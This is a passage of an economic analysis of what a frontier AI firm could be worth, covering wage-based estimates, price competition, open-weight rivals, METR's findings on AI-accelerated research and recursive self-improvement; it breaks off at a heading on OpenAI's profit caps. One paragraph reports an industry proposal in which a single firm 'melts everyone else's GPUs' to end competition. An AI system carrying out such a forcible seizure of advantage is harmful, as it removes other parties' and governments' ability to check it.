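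The 40 percent figure has weaker support. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI would affect almost 40 percent of the world's jobs, but that includes jobs where AI would help workers rather than replace them. If AI could take over only half of that work, the firm would be worth $1.7 trillion. But the affected jobs tend to be better paid, so they account for more than 40 percent of wages. General AI could also, by definition, do nearly all the mental work in them.

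Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of what AI labor costs. The company asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the lowest and highest expected performance. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute.

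Each agent cost $22.50 an hour, or 15 percent of an assumed $150 an hour for a researcher. But two researchers would cost only $12,000 for a 40-hour week, so the agents' total bill was 50 percent higher, though they got a much better result. Whether AI is cheaper than a human therefore depends on how many agent-hours replace one human hour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers at frontier firms run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing for coding agents, which is far more than a salary. Few other employers would pay that much.

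Competition will determine the market share and much of the margin. The assumed 30 percent margin is close to what Alphabet and Apple earn.

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, small errors compound quickly. Suppose AI can do 34 percent of the work instead of 40 and sells for 17 percent of the wage instead of 20, while the firm has a market share of 21 percent, a margin of 25 percent and a multiple of 21. Each of these five inputs is only about a sixth lower than before, but the firm is then worth $1.5 trillion today and is no longer a bargain. If each is about a sixth higher instead, the firm is worth over $7 trillion.

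Timing matters just as much. If the company reaches $9 trillion in three years instead of ten, it is worth $6.8 trillion today. If it takes twenty years, it is worth $1.3 trillion today, less than the illustrative price. If it takes ten years but the number of shares grows 3 percent a year, today's shares are worth $2.6 trillion in total.

The calculation leaves out one important reason for optimism. It assumes that employers will buy the same amount of work after its price falls by 80 percent, when they would probably buy more. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, which is 1 if total spending stays the same when the price falls:

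| Assumed elasticity | Amount of work bought | Yearly spending on AI work | Value of the firm today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same as now | $4.8 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | $10.7 trillion | $7.8 trillion |
| 1 | 5 times as much | $24 trillion | $17 trillion |

Wages will also change. If total wages grow 5 percent a year with the world economy, they will reach $98 trillion in ten years, which would raise the $3.5 trillion estimate to $5.7 trillion. But people who lose work to AI will look for other jobs and may accept lower pay. Employers won't pay more for AI than for a person who does the same work equally well, so falling wages would lower the price of AI.

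All this work needs compute. If costs other than compute took a fifth of revenue, the firm in the original calculation could spend about $500 billion a year on compute and still make its 30 percent margin. That is about thirteen times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Doing five times as much work would require spending much more, unless models became far cheaper to run.

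### Why superintelligence could remove the ceiling

Even in the first calculation, the firm's $360 billion profit would be three times what Nvidia made in its last full financial year. People who defend much higher valuations usually expect general AI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

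Frontier firms openly plan for this. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop", and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making it the core business plan. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company already had an AI "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

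According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop and build self-improving AI. This should worry investors as well as excite them, because if every frontier firm needs such AI to survive, most of the benefit may go into keeping up with rivals, unless one firm gets far ahead.

Faster progress could make that easier. Suppose a rival always stays six months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, by whatever measure customers care about, the leader's models are 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every three months, they are 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Whether rivals would stay six months behind depends on how easily they can copy the leader.

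Most companies eventually stop growing because their markets fill up, they become hard to manage, or their skills don't transfer well to other industries. A firm with superintelligence would have fewer of these problems. It could run as many copies of its best AI researcher or manager as its compute allowed, and the same system could learn to design drugs, chips or financial products.

The firm could sell access to this ability or use it to enter other industries. Selling is quicker, because customers already have factories, licenses and buyers. But customers will pay only part of what they expect to gain, so the firm might earn more by competing with them. Stauffer imagines companies combining advanced AI with robots that mine minerals and build power systems. A firm that competes with its customers also gives them a good reason to buy their AI elsewhere.

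Since no single market would limit the firm, its profits can be compared with the output of the whole world economy. If they equaled 5 percent of the world's $117 trillion of yearly output, the firm would make $5.9 trillion a year, eleven times the combined profits of Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon in their latest full financial years before the end of January 2026. At 25 times profit, it would be worth $146 trillion, or $56 trillion today if that point is ten years away. That is 38 times the illustrative price. The 5 percent is only an assumption, and no company has ever come close to it. But this is not a strict upper limit, because world output could grow much faster with superintelligence.

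### Whether self-improvement would speed up

Better AI helps researchers, but they may also find that each further improvement is harder than the last. The balance between the two determines whether progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before it. The total time for n doublings is then:

time = 12 months × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

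Ten doublings take about four and a half years if k is 0.8, ten years if k is 1, and 33 years if k is 1.25. When k is below 1, the formula allows any number of doublings within a finite time, which is five years if k is 0.8. Something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips, would stop that from happening, but a great deal could change first.

Anthropic's evidence shows that AI already does much of the company's engineering. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The median respondent in a March survey of 130 research employees estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain and expects that the survey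 answers were somewhat high too. As Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic published these numbers while preparing to go public, when it had an interest in impressing investors.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, then found a smaller effect on the models themselves. It sent a small team to examine Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of it.

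The gap between eight times the code and twice the progress is not surprising, since researchers also have to choose ideas and wait for experiments. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the slow parts of a job limit the whole:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original work time taken by tasks that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks get. Making 57 percent of the work eight times faster doubles the overall pace. Even if AI did that 57 percent instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.3 times. A larger speedup requires AI to take over more of the work.

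METR's estimate is uncertain. Its central figure was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models rely less on practice for the tests. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

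Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear, though someone who looked only at public models could still deny it. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But doubling the speed of research once doesn't show that the next doubling of capability will take even less time. That would require the gains to keep feeding back into research.

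In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback into three steps. Better AI has to provide more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research even if compute stays the same, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first step. They also count against economists who expected a compute shortage to cancel most of the benefit of extra labor, since progress roughly doubled without a matching increase in compute.

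Compute could still become the bottleneck later, because some improvements may work only in larger models than firms can afford to train. Davidson therefore considers runaway progress more likely than before but "far from inevitable". Even without runaway progress, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI advance two to three times faster. That would bring general AI closer and raise its present value, but would not by itself produce the $56 trillion company.

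Choosing what to research may be the hardest part to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. These rates are high partly because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

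METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from trying many small improvements, which models do well, and that brilliant new ideas are rare. If that is right, weak judgment would slow the loop but not stop it.

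### What would still limit a superintelligent firm

Much of the economy runs on physical processes that intelligence can speed up only so far. If a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them for trials in patients, it would still take seven years even if AI did everything else instantly. At a 10 percent discount rate, a seven-year wait reduces the present value of the profits by almost half. A superintelligent firm might design better trials, but Anthropic points out that it would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

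The firm would also need chips, electricity and buildings. Anthropic expects the speed of fully automated research to depend on how much compute is available and how efficiently AI can use it. If compute became scarce, much of the profit from superintelligence might go to chip makers and power producers. A firm that improved its software enough to need far less hardware would lose less of that profit to suppliers, until it wanted to run many more copies of its AI.

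Entering other industries would also take a lot of money. A better car design is worth little without a factory, workers or robots to run it, and permission to sell the car. Selling new shares to raise that money would shrink existing owners' stakes. Licensing the design to a carmaker would avoid most of the expense, but the carmaker would keep part of the profit.

Customers adopt new technology slowly, partly because they have to reorganize their work. Anthropic itself has had this problem, with engineers now producing code faster than colleagues can review it and employees coming up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A hospital or bank has stricter rules and less experience with AI, so it may need longer to change. These delays make the $56 trillion estimate very sensitive to its ten-year assumption, though they don't permanently limit the firm's size.

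### Whether capability becomes output

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in less than two years.

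The trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that moves the date when models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

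*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, so models could make rapid gains in that range without becoming much more capable. This weakens extrapolations that rely on older models, but it matters less for recent models because their horizons are well above 30 minutes.

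The larger uncertainty is whether these tasks resemble paid work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and firms can easily use them for training. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. One projection for September was that AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. At the same success rate, OpenAI's internal data gave a task length of about 12 minutes, so the projection was 133 times too long by that measure.

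The 12-minute figure is low partly because it requires 80 percent success, and OpenAI's agents can do much longer tasks some of the time. They finish 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail about 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs AI models, according to Udinmwen. Critics of Naam's comparison also suggest that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two firms. Naam cannot rule out such a lead because Anthropic has published much less detail.

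Reliability affects how much customers will pay for AI. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours and costs $600, and checking the AI's attempt takes one hour and costs $150. When the AI fails, the employee has to do the whole task. With a 50 percent success rate, the employer saves money only if the AI costs less than $150, or 25 percent of the wage cost. At 80 percent, the limit rises to $330. If the AI succeeds 99 percent of the time and nobody needs to check it, the employer could pay up to $594. An AI company can therefore earn much more from the same task by making its model more reliable, provided that competitors don't force the price down.

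Programmers already value AI tools highly. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This made the measured speedup unreliable and probably too low, since the developers who benefited most were likely to refuse. The refusals also suggest strong demand, although developers can like a tool that does little for their employer's profits.

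Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from individual lines of code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that suggest the next line to agents that work alone:

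| Measure of work | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. If the two start out equally important, one stage of production looks like this:

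output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent follows from the elasticity, and the equal weights are an assumption. Doubling the AI work raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of AI work raises it by only 26 percent, because the amount of human work doesn't grow with it.

This is strong evidence against assuming that AI will create value in proportion to the code it writes. It is weaker evidence about general AI, which by definition could also do the reviewing and managing. The researchers also found that agents take on later stages of production than the first tools did. If AI eventually replaces the human work in the formula, the 26 percent limit no longer applies, and the remaining delays would come from customers, regulators and the physical world.

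The 30 percent increase could support substantial AI revenue even before then. Suppose a developer costs an employer $150,000 a year and each extra release is worth as much as the average one. Thirty percent more releases are then worth $45,000, so the employer could pay 20 percent of that $150,000, or $30,000, for AI and still come out ahead. Valuing the tools by the 180 percent increase in commits would suggest a benefit of $270,000, six times as high.

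The extra releases may be worth less than that. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Their data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. They also couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or people just needed more time to find them. AI firms' revenue could keep growing if people do eventually find the apps, but if the apps are poor, developers will eventually have less reason to pay for so much code.

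## How much of the value competition would leave to the leading firm

General AI could save employers trillions of dollars a year without earning much for the firm that built it. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and an AI model does it equally well using $10 of computing. Each task creates $90 of value, and the price determines how the firm and the employer split it. If the firm charges $80, it keeps $70, a capture share of 78 percent, and the employer saves $20. If it charges $12, it keeps $2, or 2.2 percent. A firm with no rivals could charge close to $100, so investors need to judge how far competition would push the price toward $10.

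### How two firms can compete away the profit

Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, argued in 1883 that two firms can be enough to eliminate the profit. Suppose firms A and B sell equally good AI, each spends $10 per task, and customers always choose the cheaper one. Both start at $80 and split 100 tasks evenly:

| Step | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
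| Both charge the same | $80 | $80 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| A cuts its price | $79 | $80 | $6,900 | $0 |
| B undercuts A | $79 | $78 | $0 | $6,800 |
| The cuts end | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |

A nearly doubles its profit by cutting its price by $1. B then loses every customer unless it responds, and it earns more by undercutting A than by matching it. The cuts stop at $10, because a firm that charged less would lose money on every task and one that charged more would lose every customer.

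At that price neither firm recovers what it spent on research. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who expects this in any business with high fixed costs and low running costs, unless one or a few firms control the market. Cahn's example is airlines, which pay for a plane first and then compete to fill its seats.

Bertrand's result depends on the two products being equally good. Suppose B's model does work worth $60 to the employer and sells at its cost of $10, so the employer gains $50 by using it. A's model does work worth $100. A can charge up to $50, because the employer still gains $50 at that price. A then makes a profit of $40 per task, which equals the difference in value between the two models' work. If B's model improves until its work is worth $90, A's profit falls to $10 per task, although A's model is as useful as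 before.

### The wage-based estimate with stronger competition

Competition could lower both the price and the profit margin in the earlier estimate from the world's wages. This table keeps the same technology and the same $24 trillion of work, but assumes a price of 5 percent of the wage and a 10 percent margin:

| | Original assumptions | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of AI compared with the wage | 20% | 5% |
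| Yearly spending on AI work | $4.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| The firm's revenue, with a quarter of the market | $1.2 trillion | $300 billion |
| Profit margin after tax | 30% | 10% |
| The firm's yearly profit | $360 billion | $30 billion |
| Value at 25 times profit | $9 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| Value today, if that is ten years away | $3.5 trillion | $0.29 trillion |

If the price falls to a quarter of its earlier level and the profit margin to a third, the firm earns a twelfth of the profit on the same volume of sales. Someone who paid $1.5 trillion for the firm would then have lost about four-fifths of their money, even though it succeeded in building general AI.

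The fall would be smaller if employers bought more work at the lower price. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, they would buy about 4.5 times as much as they do now, and the firm would be worth $1.3 trillion today. That is still far less than the $7.8 trillion it would be worth at the original price and margin with the same elasticity.

### What innovators have kept in the past

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus found that innovators in US business outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total gain from innovation over the postwar period. He estimated this by comparing productivity growth with profits. When a new process cuts costs, prices stay up and profits rise if the inventor keeps the gain, but prices fall along with costs if competitors copy the process.

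They kept about 7 percent at first, and then lost it as others caught up. The formula for a steadily growing payout also works for a shrinking one. If the gains to society stay constant and the discount rate is an assumed 10 percent, innovators' profits have to shrink by about 22 percent a year to reduce 7 percent to 2.2:

7% × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.22) = 2.2%

Nordhaus applied this to the internet boom. If new technology companies could keep 90 percent of the gains from faster productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At 2.2 percent, the same calculation gives a rise of only about $150 billion.

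The original wage-based estimate already assumes that AI firms keep a small share of the value they create, so the figure lowers their estimated worth less than it may seem to. In that estimate, the AI industry makes $1.4 trillion of profit by doing $24 trillion of work at a cost of $3.4 trillion. That profit is 7 percent of the value created, the same share that innovators kept at first in Nordhaus's estimate. With stronger competition, the industry keeps only 0.5 percent. If it kept 2.2 percent, a firm with a quarter of the industry's profit would be worth about $1.1 trillion today, somewhat less than the illustrative price.

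However, Nordhaus's estimate is an average over an entire economy. It includes many ideas that nobody could patent or keep secret, and some companies kept far more than 2.2 percent. It also measures the gain to society, while part of what employers save by using AI would be workers' lost pay, which isn't a gain to society. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that a frontier firm will keep a third of the value it creates, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the share will be 1 percent or 7 percent.

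### How fast prices are falling

AI firms usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Dubach cites 2025 research by Epoch AI, which found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 depending on the task. Matching the first GPT-4 on difficult science questions cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 and less than $0.10 about three years later. That 300-fold fall is about 6.7-fold a year, slower than Epoch AI's whole range, so the 50-fold median is a poor guide to how prices fall over several years.

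Lower prices don't hurt a firm's margin if its costs fall equally fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to limit the effect of competition on prices. They also removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Since prices have fallen faster than this, sellers may have accepted lower margins, though cheaper chips also contributed to the decline.

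When prices fall, a firm that keeps the same margin earns less on each task. If a task's price falls from $10 to $1 and its cost from $6 to $0.60, the margin stays at 40 percent but the profit per task falls from $4 to $0.40. To earn the same total profit, the firm then needs to sell ten times as many tasks or offer newer models that can do more valuable ones.

Frontier firms have so far relied on newer models, but rivals are putting pressure on the prices of those models too. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Opus. Opus cost $4 per million input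 tokens, less than a seventh of GPT-4's original price, although newer models often use many more tokens per task.

### How long a lead lasts

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

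These numbers depend on the comparison date. Kimi was only 64 days behind on November 4, when its weights came out, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's history also doesn't show the gap steadily narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, which employers will often pay most for.

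The lead also changes hands among the closed firms. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, describes how OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024 with models trained to reason at length, and how Anthropic later sped up by a similar amount and overtook it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns in the lead in the autumn of 2026. An investor who pays extra for today's leader is therefore betting that the lead will stop changing hands.

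### Why a short lead can still pay

Customers pay for AI every time they use it and can move to a newer model, so a firm that always stays three months ahead can keep charging more than its rivals. The same lead would be worth little for a product that customers buy once and keep for ten years.

How much more customers should pay for a better model depends on what mistakes cost them. Suppose the best model fails on 2 percent of tasks and a free rival fails on 4 percent. If each failure costs the customer $1,000, the better model saves an average of $20 per task, and the customer should pay up to that much for it. If each failure costs $1, the better model saves only two cents per task. A small lead can therefore be very profitable in software engineering or law and almost worthless in sorting customer emails.

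According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while open-weight models greatly reduce the cost of any task they can do well enough. The best closed models then make new and more valuable tasks possible, which protects the leader as long as such tasks keep appearing. But if customers for most paid work don't care about quality beyond a certain level, open-weight models will eventually reach that level, and the leader will have to rely on the remaining work for revenue.

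Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that some companies were already looking at cheaper models and choosing more carefully which model to use for each task. They can send easy work to a cheap model and only the hard work to the best one. The leader might then keep its high prices but lose most of its volume.

A short lead is also expensive to maintain. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and stays ahead for three months. To recover that cost while it leads, the firm must earn $10 billion more than its running costs in those three months. If the lead shrinks to six weeks, it must earn the same amount in half the time. Andrew Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, warned former colleagues about this problem in July. According to Fortune, he feared that cheap models would force frontier firms to spend faster and faster while revenue never quite caught up. Ho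 advised eligible colleagues to sell some of their shares.

Unreleased models make the real lead harder to measure. Raschka notes that the closed firms may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model ready three months before selling it, its technical lead over Kimi would be about six months. The extra three months would bring in no revenue directly, but Anthropic could use the model in its own research and release it when a rival caught up. Moonshot also had its model before publishing the weights, so the closed firms' private lead could be longer or shorter than the gap between releases.

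### What could protect the leader

The cost of training a leading model is a weaker barrier than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. This is 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, and hundreds of companies could afford it.

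Finding the right algorithms costs much more than the final training run, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both researchers and chips:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

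A rival with equally good researchers would advance at 35 percent of the leader's pace if it had a tenth of the compute, and at 73 percent if it had half. So a shortage of chips can hold back a small company, but it does little to protect the leader from Google. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, though they used much of it for other purposes.

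The formula also leaves out copying. A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip the ones that failed, which makes secrecy valuable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that the major labs keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers.

Much of the secret knowledge probably concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training. Their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A rival that had copied only the initial training would have missed that improvement.

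Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of another firm's model, which is called distillation. American firms accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. Anthropic strengthened its defenses in 2026, and after two quiet months for Chinese models, some observers concluded that the defenses had worked. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample, since it appeared after the change. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own new designs. But the timing of K3.1 Pro's release can't rule out distillation, because a developer could have collected the answers earlier or found a way around the defenses. At most, it shows that the new defenses didn't stop a rival from improving quickly.

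Customer data may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train models directly on users' feedback. A firm with millions of users can see where its model fails and fix it, while the developer of a downloaded model may never learn about the failures. That advantage would grow with the number of customers. But many businesses don't let suppliers train on their data, and Google also has many users.

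A larger firm can also spread its research costs over more sales. If staying at the frontier costs an assumed $20 billion a year, that is 20 percent of revenue for a firm with $100 billion in sales and 80 percent for one with $25 billion. The smaller firm would eventually give up in an ordinary industry, but it may not have to in AI, because a cloud company can give away a model to sell more computing, and a government may support a national developer.

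Switching between models is often easy. Willison tried Kimi by pointing an existing program at a different web address and changing the model's name. Switching costs more for a company that has connected AI agents to its files, tested them and trained its staff. If moving would cost $2 million and the company spends $10 million a year on AI, a rival has to be 20 percent cheaper for the move to pay for itself within a year. This cost protects the current supplier, but better AI could reduce it, since agents could do much of the work of moving.

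An advantage in distribution probably lasts longer than any technical lead, but some firms have more of it than others. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that technology gives frontier firms only weak protection, because training a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year. He thinks that ChatGPT has a strong consumer brand and that Google has a "massive distribution advantage" for its Gemini models. Google can put AI in products that people already use, while Anthropic reaches many customers through cloud companies that also sell competing models.

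None of these protections looks strong enough to keep out every rival, but each makes the products less alike than those in Bertrand's example. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. Two firms with different strengths can both charge more than their costs, because a customer who needs one of those strengths won't switch to save a few percent.

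### Who else could take the profit

When AI models are nearly equal, most of the profit goes to whoever controls something scarcer. Suppose a chip costs its owner $2 an hour, and two equally good AI firms can each use it to earn $8 an hour from customers. If there aren't enough chips, the firms bid the rent up to almost $8, and the chip's owner keeps almost $6. If chips are plentiful, the rent falls to about $2, the AI firms compete for customers, and the $6 difference goes to customers through lower prices. An AI firm keeps a profit only if its model earns more from the same chip than its rival's does. If it can earn $10 when its rival earns $8, it outbids the rival and keeps about $2.

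Anthropic's third-quarter accounts look more like the case with scarce chips, since the company spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and made no operating profit. If its suppliers spent half of that on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia kept its 56 percent profit margin, Nvidia made about 16 cents in profit from each dollar Anthropic's customers paid. This split could change quickly if chip makers and cloud companies build too much capacity.

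Customers may not keep their gains for long either. If every law firm uses AI to write contracts at a tenth of the cost, competition among them will lower fees, and most of the saving will go to clients. A business keeps the gain only if it has something its rivals lack, such as a license or a trusted brand.

A frontier firm may do better to own the results of its AI's work than to sell the work. Azhar (2026) argues this in *What Anthropic is really listing*, in reply to people who expect falling token prices to ruin Anthropic. If Anthropic's AI can produce patents, software and scientific discoveries, the company can profit from them even when tokens are cheap. Azhar calculates that such intangible assets account for 92 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

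Patents would solve the problem Bertrand described because they make copying illegal, but a rival with an equally good model could find a different drug for the same disease, or patent the same one first. The 92 percent also includes brands and customer lists that existing companies have spent decades building, and AI doesn't transfer those to Anthropic. Azhar's reply works best for a firm whose AI can make discoveries no other firm's AI can, so it still depends on having a lead.

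### Whether superintelligence would end the competition

Some investors think this discussion of competition misses the point. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, describes people who answered doubts about OpenAI's competitive position by saying it doesn't matter because OpenAI will reach AGI first. Smith notes that some people in the field use "AGI" to mean a godlike superintelligence. A firm that controlled such a system might not have to worry about rivals selling cheaper chatbots.

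The first firm to reach superintelligence would need to stay ahead long enough to profit. The earlier estimate of a $56 trillion company assumed profits of $5.9 trillion a year that investors expected to last. If rivals caught up after three months and competed the profits away, the firm would collect only about $1.5 trillion. If this happened ten years from now, those profits would be worth $0.57 trillion today. To justify a price of $1.5 trillion today, the firm's lead would have to last about eight months, even if it began earning at the full rate of $5.9 trillion a year on the first day.

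Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a much larger advantage in capability. The leader could also stop its rivals by force. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. That would end the competition, but other firms and governments would have strong reasons to prevent it.

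Talor Anderson is right that general AI alone wouldn't justify current prices if several equally good firms sold it. Anderson also claims that only superintelligence or the collapse of rivals would justify them, but competition doesn't always destroy profits. Amazon's cloud business kept 37 percent of its 2024 revenue as operating profit, although Microsoft and Google sell similar services. If frontier AI settled into a market like that, with a few large firms and somewhat different products, a firm could earn the 25 percent after-tax margin assumed in a $1.5 trillion price.

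A rival's collapse might also help less than Anderson's claim implies. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic would gain many of its customers, but Google could keep funding its models from advertising. People could also keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded, which would limit what Anthropic could charge for today's tasks. Anthropic would still need better models to earn more.

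## How governments, company charters or catastrophe could cut shareholders' returns

Shareholders get only what remains after a company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Even a firm that reached general AI and held off its rivals might have to share the profits with a charity, a government or the victims of an accident. The earlier estimates of $3.5 trillion today for a firm selling general AI and $56 trillion for a superintelligent one left out these claims.

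### OpenAI's profit caps and their removal

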